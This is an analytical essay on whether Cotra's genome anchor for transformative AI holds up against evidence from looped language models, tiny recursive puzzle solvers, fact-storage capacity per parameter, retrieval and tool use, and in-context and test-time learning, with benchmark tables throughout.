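Ouro 1.4B repeats its whole stack of layers four times, so it uses about 8 FLOP per parameter per token. Geiping and colleagues' model has 1.5 billion parameters inside its loop and 2 billion outside it. With 32 passes through the loop, it uses 2 × (2 + 32 × 1.5) = 100 billion FLOP per token, or about 29 FLOP per parameter.

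| Model | Passes | FLOP per parameter per token | How many times more the anchor needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 1 | 2 | 670,000 |
| Ouro 1.4B | 4 | 8 | 170,000 |
| Geiping and colleagues' model | 32 | 29 | 47,000 |
| Genome anchor, at ten tokens a second | – | 1.3 million | – |

Even 29 is within the range Cotra gave for ordinary networks. A model that repeated all its layers would need about 670,000 passes per token to match the anchor.

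### Looped language models

Both of these are general language models. Geiping and colleagues trained theirs on 795 billion tokens, choosing the number of passes at random for each training step, averaging 32. They also trained a twin that made only one pass. After 180 billion tokens, the looped model scored 9.0% on GSM8K, the test of school arithmetic, and the twin scored 1.8%. On SciQ, which mostly tests recall of scientific facts, the scores were closer, at 81% and 73%.

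They estimate that the looped model used about as much training computation per token as a plain model with 32 billion parameters, and nine times as much as its twin. The comparison with the twin therefore shows that looping improves performance at a fixed parameter count, but not that it is a good use of computation. By the end of training, the looped model scored 34.8% on GSM8K, ahead of one plain 7-billion-parameter model (28.9%) and far behind a newer one (61.9%). Both plain 7-billion-parameter models were trained on several times as much text as the looped model.

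The Ouro models trained on 7.7 trillion tokens and have stronger scores. The table below shows results from tests by Zhu and colleagues, with MMLU-Pro scores from before the models' reasoning training and AIME scores from after it.

| Model | Parameters, billions | Size of a plain model with the same FLOP per token, billions | MMLU-Pro, % | AIME 2025, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 | 1.7 | 37.3 | 22.0 |
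| Ouro 1.4B | 1.4 | 5.6 | 48.6 | 46.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 | 4 | 51.4 | 51.3 |
| Ouro 2.6B | 2.6 | 10.4 | 55.7 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 8 | 53.7 | 66.7 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that looping makes parameters two to three times as effective. The Ouro models roughly match plain models two to three times their size on MMLU-Pro, but they use more computation per token than those models. They also trained on different text, including a late stage rich in worked solutions. The comparison includes no plain model trained on the same text, so it can't separate the effect of the text from that of looping.

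VibeThinker-1.5B, a model without looping, scored 74.4% on AIME 2025, so better training can add more than looping did here. Zhu and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on Ouro, without significant gains. One obstacle was that the standard software for quickly generating many attempts is designed for a fixed amount of computation per token.

More passes helped only up to about the number used in training, which was four for most of the run:

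| Passes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B, MMLU, % | 41.2 | 60.4 | 66.7 | 67.5 | 65.8 | 64.5 |
| Ouro 1.4B, AIME 2025, % | 0.3 | 25.0 | 43.3 | 46.3 | 43.0 | 38.0 |
| Ouro 2.6B, AIME 2025, % | 2.0 | 40.7 | 50.7 | 50.3 | 46.0 | 24.3 |

Training with a random number of passes seems to prevent this decline, but the gains still level off. On a set of hard science questions, the model by Geiping and colleagues stopped improving after 8 to 12 passes when the prompt contained only the question. When the prompt also included 25 to 50 solved examples, the model kept improving up to about 32 passes. Extra passes may therefore help more when the model has more material to process.

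### Reasoning and knowledge

Zhu and colleagues tested separately whether looping helps a model store facts and whether it helps a model use them. They trained models with 1 to 40 million parameters on invented biographies and measured how much each could recall. Looped and plain models both stored about 2 bits per parameter.

In a second test, models had to evaluate long arithmetic expressions without writing out intermediate steps. On the longest expressions, a plain model with three layers was right 11% of the time, and one with twelve layers was right 35% of the time. A model that ran three layers four times was right 92% of the time, with the same amount of computation as the twelve-layer model and about a quarter of the parameters. This is the clearest case of reuse replacing parameters, but the task suits reuse because the same few rules apply at every step.

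Results from 2026 are more mixed for ordinary text. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained 116 models with one, two, four or eight passes and extended the usual loss formula to include looping. In place of the parameter count, they used

effective parameters = parameters outside the loop + r^φ × parameters inside it

where r is the number of passes. If φ were 1, repeating a block would be as good as adding new ones, and if it were 0, repetition would add nothing. They measured 0.46, so four passes through a block are worth about 1.9 separate blocks. At four passes, a model with 410 million parameters matches a plain one with 580 million, but costs as much to train as a plain one with a billion.

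If this formula held at the anchor's 670,000 passes, a model with 750 million parameters would have an effective size of about 360 billion, but it would need as much computation as a plain model with 5 × 10¹⁴ parameters. The formula cannot support an extrapolation this large. Schwethelm and colleagues describe it as a local approximation that ignores any ceiling, and their experiments stopped at eight passes.

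They found no consistent effect on mathematics or reasoning, perhaps because their models were too small to do either well. Larger experiments are more favourable. *Tying the Loop* (2026) cites Parcae, a looped model with 770 million parameters, almost exactly the anchor's number. Parcae matches a plain model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on the same data.

In *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026) report that, at trillion-token scale, a looped mixture-of-experts model matched an unlooped one about twice its size on reasoning tests, with equal training computation. This is the best evidence that looping can reduce the number of parameters a model needs without adding training computation, at least for reasoning. But a twofold reduction is far smaller than the 400,000-fold reduction that the anchor assumes.

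Looping doesn't add storage, but this matters less for the anchor because a model can look up facts. Geiping and colleagues argue that their model lacked facts more than ability. When they supplied a relevant fact with each question, its score on a science test rose from 38.2% to 49.2%. But a plain model with 12 billion parameters gained slightly more from the same help, so the rise is weak evidence about looping.

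### Tiny models for single kinds of puzzle

Much smaller looped models have drawn attention for their scores on ARC-AGI, a test in which the solver sees two or three pairs of coloured grids per puzzle and must produce the grid that completes another pair. These models are not language models. Their developers train them from scratch to solve one kind of puzzle, which is all they can do.

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025), by Guan Wang and colleagues, introduced a 27-million-parameter model of the same name (HRM). One of its two small networks updates its state twice for each update of the other, a design the paper justifies by analogy with the brain. The model runs up to 16 rounds of updates, each starting from the state the previous round reached, and proposes an answer after each one. During training, every round's answer is graded, a method called deep supervision.

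ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI test, examined HRM in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025). The paper that introduced HRM had claimed a score of 41% on ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the test. According to an outside summary, *ARC Prize Team's HRM Analysis*, the model scored 32% on that version's hidden puzzles and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

The brain-like hierarchy mattered little. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) cites ARC Prize's finding that the hierarchy raised the score only from 35.7% to 39.0%, while deep supervision raised it from 19% to 39%. ARC Prize also found that most of the performance came from memorizing solutions to the puzzles used in the evaluation, and that other puzzles contributed little.

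Jolicoeur-Martineau then replaced the two networks with a single two-layer network, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). It keeps the question, a current answer and a scratch state. It updates the scratch state six times, then the answer once, and runs this cycle three times in each of up to 16 rounds.

| Model | Parameters, millions | Hard Sudoku, % | Hard mazes, % | ARC-AGI-1, % | ARC-AGI-2, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
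| Plain network | 27 | 0 | 0 | 21.0 | 0 |
| HRM | 27 | 55.0 | 74.5 | 40.3 | 5.0 |
| TRM | 7 | 74.7 | 85.3 | 44.6 | 7.8 |
| TRM, variant without attention | 5–19 | 87.4 | 0 | 29.6 | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671,000 | 0 | 0 | 15.8 | 1.3 |

The comparison with DeepSeek-R1 favors the small models because they trained specifically on these puzzles. Another large language model, Grok 4, scored 66.7% on ARC-AGI-1. The variant that does best at Sudoku solves no mazes, even after training on them, which shows how much these designs depend on the puzzle.

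The figure of 7 million parameters also leaves out the 512 numbers that TRM learns for each altered version of each ARC-AGI puzzle. Each puzzle has about 1,000 of these versions, with colours swapped or grids rotated, so the 960 puzzles Jolicoeur-Martineau lists for ARC-AGI-1 and a related set add about 490 million numbers. Many of these must be redundant, but they hold information learned in training, and they count under the rule used here for embedding tables. Including them makes TRM close to genome-sized, and it solves only grid puzzles.

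TRM applies its shared network 3 × 7 × 16 = 336 times to produce a full answer, which takes about 670 FLOP per network parameter for each cell of the grid. That is still 2,000 times less than the anchor requires per token. Accuracy on Sudoku also stopped improving with more computation, peaking at 42 layers' worth per round and falling three points lower at 72.

### Large networks generated from small ones

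A small network can also provide more computation per parameter by generating a large network, as in the genomic bottleneck experiment by Shuvaev and colleagues. In the version that scored 94% on handwritten digits, the small network has 2,000 parameters, and the large network uses about 640 FLOP per small-network parameter to classify one image. That ratio is nearly the same as TRM's.

The advantage of this approach over looping is that the generated weights can differ from layer to layer and can be trained further. But the ratio rises only in proportion to the compression, so matching the anchor would take about 670,000-fold compression, and the digit classifier had already lost accuracy at a little over 1,000-fold.

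### Whether Cotra's objection still holds

These results weaken the objection for designs that use each parameter tens or hundreds of times, but barely weaken it for designs that use each parameter about a million times, as the anchor requires. Cotra expected a high ratio to require much more specific knowledge of how intelligence works. Looped language models need very little such knowledge, since they repeat standard layers, and the part of HRM modelled on the brain contributed little to its performance.

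Her argument that researchers would already be using such designs is stronger. Looping mainly saves memory. It saves training computation only if the repeated layers learn more from each token, and Schwethelm and colleagues found that looped models had a slightly higher loss than plain ones at equal computation. Looped models also have not yet been shown to learn from as little data as her argument assumes. Ouro 1.4B was trained on about 5,500 tokens per parameter, 200 times as many data points per parameter as in her worked example, although its developers were not trying to minimize the amount of text.

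She also doubted that SGD could search such a space, and training has been difficult even with few passes. In one failed run by Geiping and colleagues, the model learned to ignore its repeated state, so 32 passes did no better than one. Zhu and colleagues began with eight passes and cut them to four when the loss became unstable.

Calculating the adjustments through every pass also takes more memory as the number of passes grows. Developers can save memory by calculating them through only the last few passes, but a shortcut of this kind lowered φ from 0.46 to 0.38 in experiments by Schwethelm and colleagues. A more severe version cut TRM's accuracy on Sudoku from 87.4% to 56.5%. Hundreds of thousands of passes would probably require a different training method.

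## Factual knowledge, retrieval and tools

Looping lets a small model compute more without increasing how much it can store. Every fact a model can state from memory takes up part of a fixed number of weights, so small models should fall furthest behind on factual questions. How much this matters for the genome anchor depends on how much information each parameter can hold and how well a model can use facts stored elsewhere.

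### Measuring storage per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much information models store by training them on biographies of invented people. A program gave each person a random name, gender, birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer, and wrote these details in English sentences. Because the details were random, a model could not work them out from anything else, and Allen-Zhu and Li knew exactly how much information they contained. A birth date was one of 12 × 28 × 200 = 67,200 possibilities, or 16 bits. Each person's details, excluding the name, came to 47.6 bits.

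A model can also know something partly, so the calculation uses the probability it gives to the correct details:

bits stored about a person = 47.6 + log₂(probability of the correct details)

If a model has stored the year and month of someone's birth but gives each of the 28 days an equal chance, it is missing log₂ 28, or 4.8, bits. The storage per parameter is the total number of bits stored for everyone, plus a few more for each name, divided by the number of parameters.

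Models with 1 million to 500 million parameters, trained on biographies, stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. Their depth and width made little difference. A model had to see each fact about 1,000 times in training to store 2 bits per parameter, and with 100 exposures it stored about 1. Models trained on varied wordings of each biography could also answer questions about the person, while those trained on a single wording could recite it but could hardly use the facts in it.

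Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter, using random data. They trained models with up to 20 million parameters on strings of 64 tokens, with each token chosen at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token therefore carries 11 bits, and each string 704. Anyone who has the model needs far fewer bits to write down a string it has memorized, and Morris and colleagues counted the bits saved as storage. They increased the number of strings until total storage stopped growing. A model with 6.9 million parameters levelled off at 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 strings.

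The two experiments count different things. A model that learns biographies must also learn English sentence patterns and how to get from a name to a birth date. Allen-Zhu and Li include the parameters used for this in their total, but don't count what those parameters store as facts. Morris and colleagues used random strings, which leave nothing else to learn. They also trained for much longer. At their settings, a model with 36,000 strings would see each one more than 50,000 times, though Allen-Zhu and Li doubt that longer training would have raised their own figure. Allen-Zhu and Li calculated their 2-bit figure from the model's probabilities, although Morris and colleagues describe it as an estimate made by rounding weights, which was a separate experiment.

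Other set-ups give different figures. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter for small transformers that had to memorize random labels. For facts in ordinary language, 2 bits per parameter seems the best single figure, since the experiment behind it is the closest to the real task.

At 2 bits per parameter, the genome's 6 × 10⁹ bits correspond to 3 billion parameters, and at 3.6 bits, to 1.7 billion. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that rounding a trained model's parameters from 16 bits to 8 barely reduced the facts it stored, while rounding them to 4 bits cut storage from 2 bits per parameter to 0.7. Since more parameters fit in the same space when each takes fewer bits, a 750-megabyte model could hold 0.75 billion bits of facts at 16 bits per parameter, 1.5 billion at 8, and about 1 billion at 4.

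### What fits into a small model

| Storage per parameter | 0.75 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit (facts seen about 100 times) | 0.75 billion bits | 8 billion bits |
| 2 bits (facts seen about 1,000 times) | 1.5 billion bits | 16 billion bits |
| 3.6 bits (random strings) | 2.7 billion bits | 29 billion bits |

English Wikipedia had 4.5 billion words in early 2024. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English textbooks contain fewer than 16 billion more. They believe, but have not measured, that all these words together hold fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which works out at about 0.7 bits per word, or 3 billion bits for Wikipedia alone. If they are right, a genome-sized model storing 2 bits per parameter could hold about half of Wikipedia's facts, and a model with 8 billion parameters could hold all the facts in Wikipedia and the textbooks.

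Storing the exact wording would take far more space. Good language models compress text to roughly one bit per character, so at six characters a word, Wikipedia's text comes to 27 billion bits.

Real models hold much less than these limits suggest, because web text mixes facts with other material and repeats most of them fewer than a thousand times. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk, models that saw each fact 100 times stored 20 times less of the useful knowledge than they did without the junk. Putting a marker such as a website's name in front of the useful text reduced the loss to a factor of two, because the models learned to prioritize text with that marker. With 1,000 exposures to each fact, the loss was a factor of 1.3 even without a marker.

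*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* summarizes a much more pessimistic estimate by Lu and colleagues (2024), who calculated that memorizing every fact in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. The two estimates do not directly conflict, because Wikidata lists many things that no encyclopedia article would mention. But they show how much the required model size depends on which facts a model should know.

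### Scores on factual questions

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* tested models on about 1,300 questions, from famous facts to the research fields of little-known computer scientists. Across 93 downloadable models, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points. The fitted line gives these scores:

| Total parameters, billions | Facts recalled, % |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 22 |
| 2.5 | 31 |
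| 8 | 39 |
| 70 | 54 |
| 700 | 69 |

Individual models usually fall within 8 points of the line. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, whose size is not public, scored 82.6%. For mixture-of-experts models, the total parameter count predicted the score much better than the active count, which supports using the total count to compare a model with the genome.

Part of this trend comes from how the test was built. The paper sorted questions by difficulty according to which of six models, ordered by size, could answer them. It then dropped the questions, about 15%, that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong. This guarantees some rise with size, but it cannot explain the whole trend, because the line also fits models from developers whose models were not used in the sorting.

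The score also counts a refusal as a wrong answer. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61.9% and the older Claude Opus 4.5 scored 71.1%, probably because the newer model refuses more often. A low score can therefore reflect refusals as well as missing knowledge.

A test called AA-Omniscience separates the two. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 questions on 42 subjects in fields such as law, medicine and software. One asks for the energy content of coal coke to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton, "25" counts as partly correct, and "28.0" is wrong. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident. The main measures are

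index = 100 × (correct − wrong) / all questions

hallucination rate = wrong / (all questions − correct)

The hallucination rate is how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. The figures for Claude Fable 5.1 come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, which tracks newer models, and those for MiniCPM5-2B follow from the results given earlier. The share of wrong answers is calculated from the other published figures.

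| Model | Correct, % | Wrong, % | Partly correct or unanswered, % | Index | Hallucination rate, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) | 67 | 24 | 9 | 43 | 73 |
| GPT-5, high effort (2025) | 39 | 49 | 12 | −10 | 81 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus (2025) | 36 | 31 | 33 | 5 | 49 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16 | 22 | 62 | −6 | 26 |
| MiniCPM5-2B (2026) | 8 | up to 21 | at least 71 | about −13 | up to 23 |

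The small model scores about an eighth as high as the best large one on this measure of knowledge. It also declines to answer much more often, and its hallucination rate is low because it refuses most questions. When it does answer, it is fully correct only about 28% of the time. An even smaller relative, MiniCPM5-1B, has a hallucination rate of 1%, the lowest that Artificial Analysis lists. Without its share of correct answers, that rate is little evidence of factual knowledge, since a model that refused every question would have a rate of zero.

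### The Compression-Coverage Hypothesis

VibeThinker-3B, the small model from Weibo that rivals the largest models in competition mathematics, does less well on GPQA-Diamond, the test of graduate-level science. These are the scores that Xu and colleagues list:

| Model | Total parameters, billions | GPQA-Diamond, % |
|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4.6 | 76.2 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12 | 78.8 |
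| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 | 71.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 | 80.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 | 82.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1,000 | 87.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | unknown | 91.9 |

Voting over 32 attempts raised VibeThinker-3B's score only to 72.9%. Xu and colleagues explain this pattern with their Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis. On their account, reasoning with checkable answers consists of a limited set of operations, such as searching, applying constraints, correcting errors and combining steps. A model can reuse these operations on any problem, so they compress into few parameters. They argue that facts don't compress this way, because knowing one capital city doesn't help with the next, so a model needs more parameters to cover each additional fact.

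*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* expresses a similar idea as a sum:

N = N_fact + N_procedure + N_language

Better training can reduce the number of parameters a model needs for procedures and language, but the number it needs for facts (N_fact) is always at least the number of bits in those facts divided by the number of bits each parameter can store.

Andrej Karpathy's "cognitive core", the billion-parameter model mentioned earlier, is a bolder version that would keep general problem-solving methods and look up most facts. Xu and colleagues think that large models will remain better suited to broad knowledge and general ability, and that small ones will complement them. This matters for the genome anchor because a transformative model needs general ability. If Xu and colleagues are right, a compact reasoner would still need a large model alongside it, so only Karpathy's version makes a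 genome-sized transformative model likely.

Some evidence suggests that reasoning and knowledge can vary separately. Jackson and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B did well on AA-Omniscience although newer models beat it on general tests, while GPT-OSS-120B did well on general tests but poorly on AA-Omniscience. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, letting models reason before answering raised their factual scores by an average of only 2.3 points across 30 pairs. The gain was largest on moderately obscure facts and vanished on the most obscure ones. Reasoning can apparently help a model recall facts it has partly stored, but not facts it never stored. The earlier comparison of models from different years also showed that factual recall at a fixed size has hardly improved, while reasoning scores have risen steeply.

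GPQA-Diamond is weaker evidence for the hypothesis than Xu and colleagues suggest. Qwen3.5-4B beats VibeThinker-3B with only slightly more parameters, while GPT-OSS-20B has nearly seven times as many parameters as VibeThinker-3B and scores only about one point higher. The benchmark has 198 questions, so a six-point gap could be chance, but VibeThinker-3B's 17-point gap to Kimi K2.5 could not. MiniCPM5-2B also scores 70.2% on GPQA-Diamond but answers only 8% of AA-Omniscience correctly, so a model can do fairly well on hard science questions while knowing few facts. VibeThinker-3B began as a model specialized in code, so it may know less science than a model of its size could.

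### Whether reasoning can do without stored facts

Mathematics also requires facts, including theorems, standard tricks and the kinds of problem to which each applies, but competition mathematics uses relatively few of them. If it requires 5,000 results of 1,000 bits each, a model that stores 2 bits per parameter could hold them all in 2.5 million parameters, less than a thousandth of VibeThinker-3B. Past contests also repeat these results constantly, and models store facts well when the training data repeats them. VibeThinker's success could therefore mean that reasoning in general can be compressed into a small model, or only that competition mathematics requires few facts. Medicine and law require many more, so a small model's success in mathematics doesn't show that it could reason well in those fields.

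A doctor, for example, has to suspect a rare disease before looking it up, and suspecting it from a few symptoms takes knowledge of many diseases. A model with almost no medical facts might reason perfectly about any disease somebody named and still never think of the right one.

It is also unclear whether anyone could remove the facts from a model and keep the reasoning. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models stored 2 bits per parameter even without feed-forward layers, where researchers usually think facts are stored. The attention layers, which move information between tokens, could also hold facts. This suggests that knowledge can spread through the whole network. But *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites several studies that traced individual facts to particular places in ordinary models and edited them there. Editing one fact is very different from removing most of them, and the scores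 that Xu and colleagues rely on do not test whether reasoning would survive such a removal.

A developer could instead train a model from the start on text with few facts. But people mostly show how to reason by working through a particular subject, so such text would also contain few examples of good reasoning outside mathematics and code.

### How a model looks things up

Retrieval means finding relevant text and putting it into the model's input. A common version works like this:

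1. Before anyone asks a question, a program splits a library of documents into passages of a few hundred words. A separate neural network turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. The user asks a question, and the same network turns it into a vector too. The language model may first rewrite the question as a better search query.
3. The program compares the question's vector q with each passage's vector d and picks the passages with the highest similarity, (q · d) / (|q| × |d|). For q = (0.6, 0.8), a passage at (0.8, 0.6) has a similarity of 0.96, and one at (−0.8, 0.6) has a similarity of 0.
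4. The program puts the best passages into the model's input, ahead of the question.
5. The model reads them and writes its answer.

Tool use gives the model more control. The developer describes the available tools, such as a search engine, a calculator or a computer's command line, in the model's input. To use one, the model writes a request in a fixed format. The software that runs the model carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. The model then either answers or makes another request.

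Neither method changes the weights, and both take little compute. A model with 3 billion parameters needs about 1.5 × 10¹³ FLOP to read five 500-token passages, a sixteenth of what it uses to write a 40,000-token chain of thought.

The possible gain is large. If a model looks up every answer, its accuracy is

chance of finding the right passage × chance of reading it correctly

If the two steps succeed 80% and 90% of the time, a genome-sized model would answer 72% of the questions in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* correctly, up from 22%. That would close 83% of its gap to GPT-5.5. To match GPT-5.5, it would need about 91% at both steps. The 80% and 90% are assumptions, and a small model may well do worse.

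### What lookup has achieved

The evidence favours retrieval for single obscure facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites a 2023 study by Mallen and colleagues in which retrieval succeeded on unpopular facts that models failed to recall. Supplying a relevant fact with each question also helped Geiping and colleagues' looped model on a science test, but people had already chosen the fact, so the model did not have to search for it.

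On GDPval-AA, the test built from tasks in 44 occupations, Artificial Analysis gives each model a web browser and a command line. With these tools, MiniCPM5-2B got the strong score described earlier, although it can recall few facts from memory. Gemma 4 E4B had the same tools and more than three times as many parameters but scored far lower, so the tools evidently do little for a model that cannot use them well. There are no scores for the same models working without tools, so it is unclear how much of MiniCPM5-2B's result came from search.

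Human scores on GPQA-Diamond suggest that search does not make up for a lack of expertise. According to Artificial Analysis, experts with doctorates in the field answer 65% of the questions correctly, while skilled people from other fields reach only 34% with full access to the web. Guessing would score 25%, so even if the non-experts could only have guessed without the web, searching closed less than a quarter of their gap to the experts. They could read and reason, and the relevant facts were mostly online, but they lacked a trained understanding of the subject, which is hard to acquire while answering a single question.

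Another way to add memory is to give a model extra parameters that it uses only occasionally. These parameters hold facts almost as well as parameters used for every token. Allen-Zhu and Li trained mixture-of-experts models with 32 experts, which used 8.8% of their parameters for each token. The models stored only 1.3 times less than dense models of the same total size.

OpenBMB's models give a rough real-world comparison. Artificial Analysis' *MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B is the highest-scoring open weights model under 4B active parameters* (2026) describes a model that uses 2.8 billion of its 15 billion parameters for each token, about as many as MiniCPM5-2B has in total. It scores −2 on the AA-Omniscience index, compared with about −13 for the smaller model and 44 for GPT-6 Astra, the highest score listed in September. The larger model's score is thus about a fifth of the way from the smaller model's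 to GPT-6 Astra's. The additional parameters may not explain all of this gain, because the larger model may also have had better training, and the index rises if a model merely refuses more of the questions it would get wrong. The larger model is also too large to count as genome-sized.

### What the model still has to do itself

A model must first detect when it needs to look something up. Jackson and colleagues point out that poorly calibrated models call tools when they don't need them and fail to call them when they do. Small models may have an advantage here, since MiniCPM5-2B declines most questions it cannot answer, and software could turn each refusal into a search. It is harder to trigger a search when a model is confident in a wrong answer.

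The model also needs stored knowledge to choose what to search for. In an example from Jackson and colleagues, an employee uses an abbreviation that means one thing in accounting and another in medicine. If the model has learned only the meaning the employee doesn't intend, it will search for the wrong thing and find plenty of material. They conclude that stored knowledge is partly a prerequisite for effective search, not merely an alternative to it. That seems right, but recognizing a topic may take much less knowledge than recalling its details. A model that has learned which diseases exist and roughly what they look like could look up the drug doses.

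Retrieved information can also be wrong or ambiguous. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* checked candidate questions drawn from Wikidata against other web sources. In the most obscure group, between a third and almost half of one set failed the check. About 12% of the harder Wikidata questions also used an ambiguous name, such as "Madonna and Child", the title of many paintings. A model that trusts the first result would repeat such errors. To decide which of two sources is wrong, it needs some sense of what is plausible, which comes partly from stored knowledge.

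Finally, many tasks require several facts. A model that finds and reads each fact correctly 72% of the time gets all three right on only 37% of three-part questions. Often the second search depends on the result of the first, so an early mistake misdirects the later ones. The model also has to connect passages that no single search would return together. An expert who remembers both facts may see the connection without looking for it.

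### External memory and the genome

Comparing a small model with a genome is fairer when the model has external memory, because a genome encodes only a learner. If the facts are stored externally, the model's parameters can be used for whatever the genome's bytes are supposed to correspond to. Poor scores on AA-Omniscience are then weak evidence against the anchor, as long as the model can search well.

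The library is much larger than the genome, since Wikipedia's text alone takes up about 27 gigabytes, or 36 times as much. Leaving the library out of the count still seems reasonable, because people use libraries too and nobody adds them to the genome's size.

This rule fails when a larger model writes the library. Suppose a frontier model filled it with millions of pages of worked procedures, covering nearly every situation a small model might face at work. The small model could succeed by finding the right page and following it, and much of the ability would be in the pages rather than its weights. Its success would be weak evidence of how many parameters a transformative model needs.

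Human memory also differs from a library because the genome builds a brain whose synapses change as it learns, and the anchor depends on this difference. After a year at a company, an accountant no longer has to look up how it works. A model with a library can save notes about the company, but it has to find and read them again each time, and its understanding of them does not improve over the year.

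## Learning new tasks from few examples

Cotra thinks the ability that was most important for evolution to find was learning new tasks quickly, as an accountant does when working out how a new company runs. Her argument for the genome anchor is about how many parameters a fast learner takes up, not how many its finished skills do. Learning an unfamiliar task therefore tests the anchor more directly than answering science questions does.

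### Why Cotra expected fast learning to matter

Cotra began by pointing out that SGD needs much more practice than people do. By her count, GPT-3 had read for the equivalent of 3,000 years and was still much less useful than a person in nearly every job that involves language. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota trained on 7,000 years of play, while professional players need a few years. Researchers had used SGD for decades without making it dramatically more efficient, so she doubted that anyone would soon write an algorithm that learns as efficiently as a person.

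A transformative model would have to learn new tasks from few examples, because new jobs and new fields of research contain things its training did not cover. Cotra expected the solution to be meta-learning, in which SGD slowly trains a model that has its own, faster way of learning. Dogs and crows can learn skills their ancestors never needed, which suggests to her that evolution selected for learning itself. It may take a lifetime to show which of two animals learns better, so the genome anchor assumes a horizon of years.

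Animals also inherit some skills ready-made. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (CSHL) reports that the compressed networks of Shuvaev and colleagues could play games such as Space Invaders before any training. If much of the genome codes for such skills, the part that codes for learning is smaller than 750 megabytes.

### The game-player that did not exist

If the anchor were right, Cotra argued, the model she imagined learning video games as well as a person should have been cheap to train by 2020. She assumed 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second and one data point, an hour spent learning a game, for each of its 750 million parameters:

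10¹¹ × 3,600 × 7.5 × 10⁸ = 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP

At her price of 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, that is $2.7 million. She gave $2.25 million because she counted 3,000 seconds in an hour instead of 3,600. The error does not affect her argument, since the model would have cost less than GPT-3 at either figure. She took the absence of such a model as "substantial evidence" against the anchor.

Her assumption of one data point per parameter matters far more. She used her scaling formula, K × P^α, for the ordinary network in the same comparison and for the genome anchor itself, not this assumption.

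| Model that learns new games | Parameters, billions | Data points per parameter | Training FLOP | Cost in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 3 | 22 | 2 × 10²⁵ | $200 million |
| Genome-sized, one data point per parameter | 0.75 | 1 | 2.7 × 10²³ | $2.7 million |
| Genome-sized, scaling formula | 0.75 | 29 | 7.7 × 10²⁴ | $77 million |

By her own formula, the genome-sized model would have taken over 20 times as much computation as GPT-3. It is not surprising that nobody spent $77 million on a program for learning video games, so the lack of one in 2020 was weak evidence against the anchor.

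It would be stronger evidence today. At $2 an hour for a graphics processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, the $77 million run would now cost about $11 million. The design would not be unusual either, because at ten tokens a second the model would use 13 FLOP per parameter per token, between the ratios of the two looped language models described earlier. It might be harder to find 20 billion hours of play, in games varied enough that memorizing them doesn't help, than to raise the money.

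### Learning within the prompt

Language models already learn new tasks in two ways that need no such training run. One is in-context learning, which leaves the weights alone:

1. The user puts a few solved examples in the prompt, followed by an unsolved case.
2. The model processes the examples and keeps a record of its internal states for each token.
3. While it works on the new case, its attention layers draw on this record, so a pattern in the examples can change its answer.
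4. The next session starts from the same weights, normally without the record.

Much of what looks like learning here is recognition of a task learned in training. A model given three film reviews marked "positive" or "negative" can already do the task and needs the examples only for the format. Cotra made this point about GPT-3, most of whose tasks a person could do in under a minute from the description alone. A test of learning has to include something the model can't have learned already, such as labels with their meanings swapped or a rule invented after training.

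To measure how this ability depends on size, researchers would need models of several sizes, all trained on the same text. They would compare how much each model's accuracy rises as it sees more examples of an invented rule. A small model that goes from 10% to 50% has learned more from the examples than a large one that goes from 60% to 70%, even though its final score is lower.

The ARC-AGI puzzles test roughly the right ability, since each follows its own rule and needs no language or specialist knowledge, but their published scores do not isolate the effect of model size. DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, solved 1.3% of ARC-AGI-2. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released ten months later, solved 31%, but Google has not published its size. R1's parameter count was evidently not enough for it to do well, but this comparison can't show how few parameters a model needs to solve these puzzles.

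### Training on each puzzle

The other way is test-time training, which briefly changes the weights for each new task. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, credit it with the top scores in both the 2024 and 2025 ARC contests. A typical system works like this:

1. A puzzle arrives with about three solved pairs of grids and an unsolved one. The program hides the answer to one solved pair and uses the others as examples, so three pairs make three practice puzzles.
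2. It rotates and reflects the grids and swaps their colours. With eight orientations and ten colourings, the three practice puzzles become 240.
3. It trains the model on them for a short time, usually adjusting only a small add-on called an adapter.
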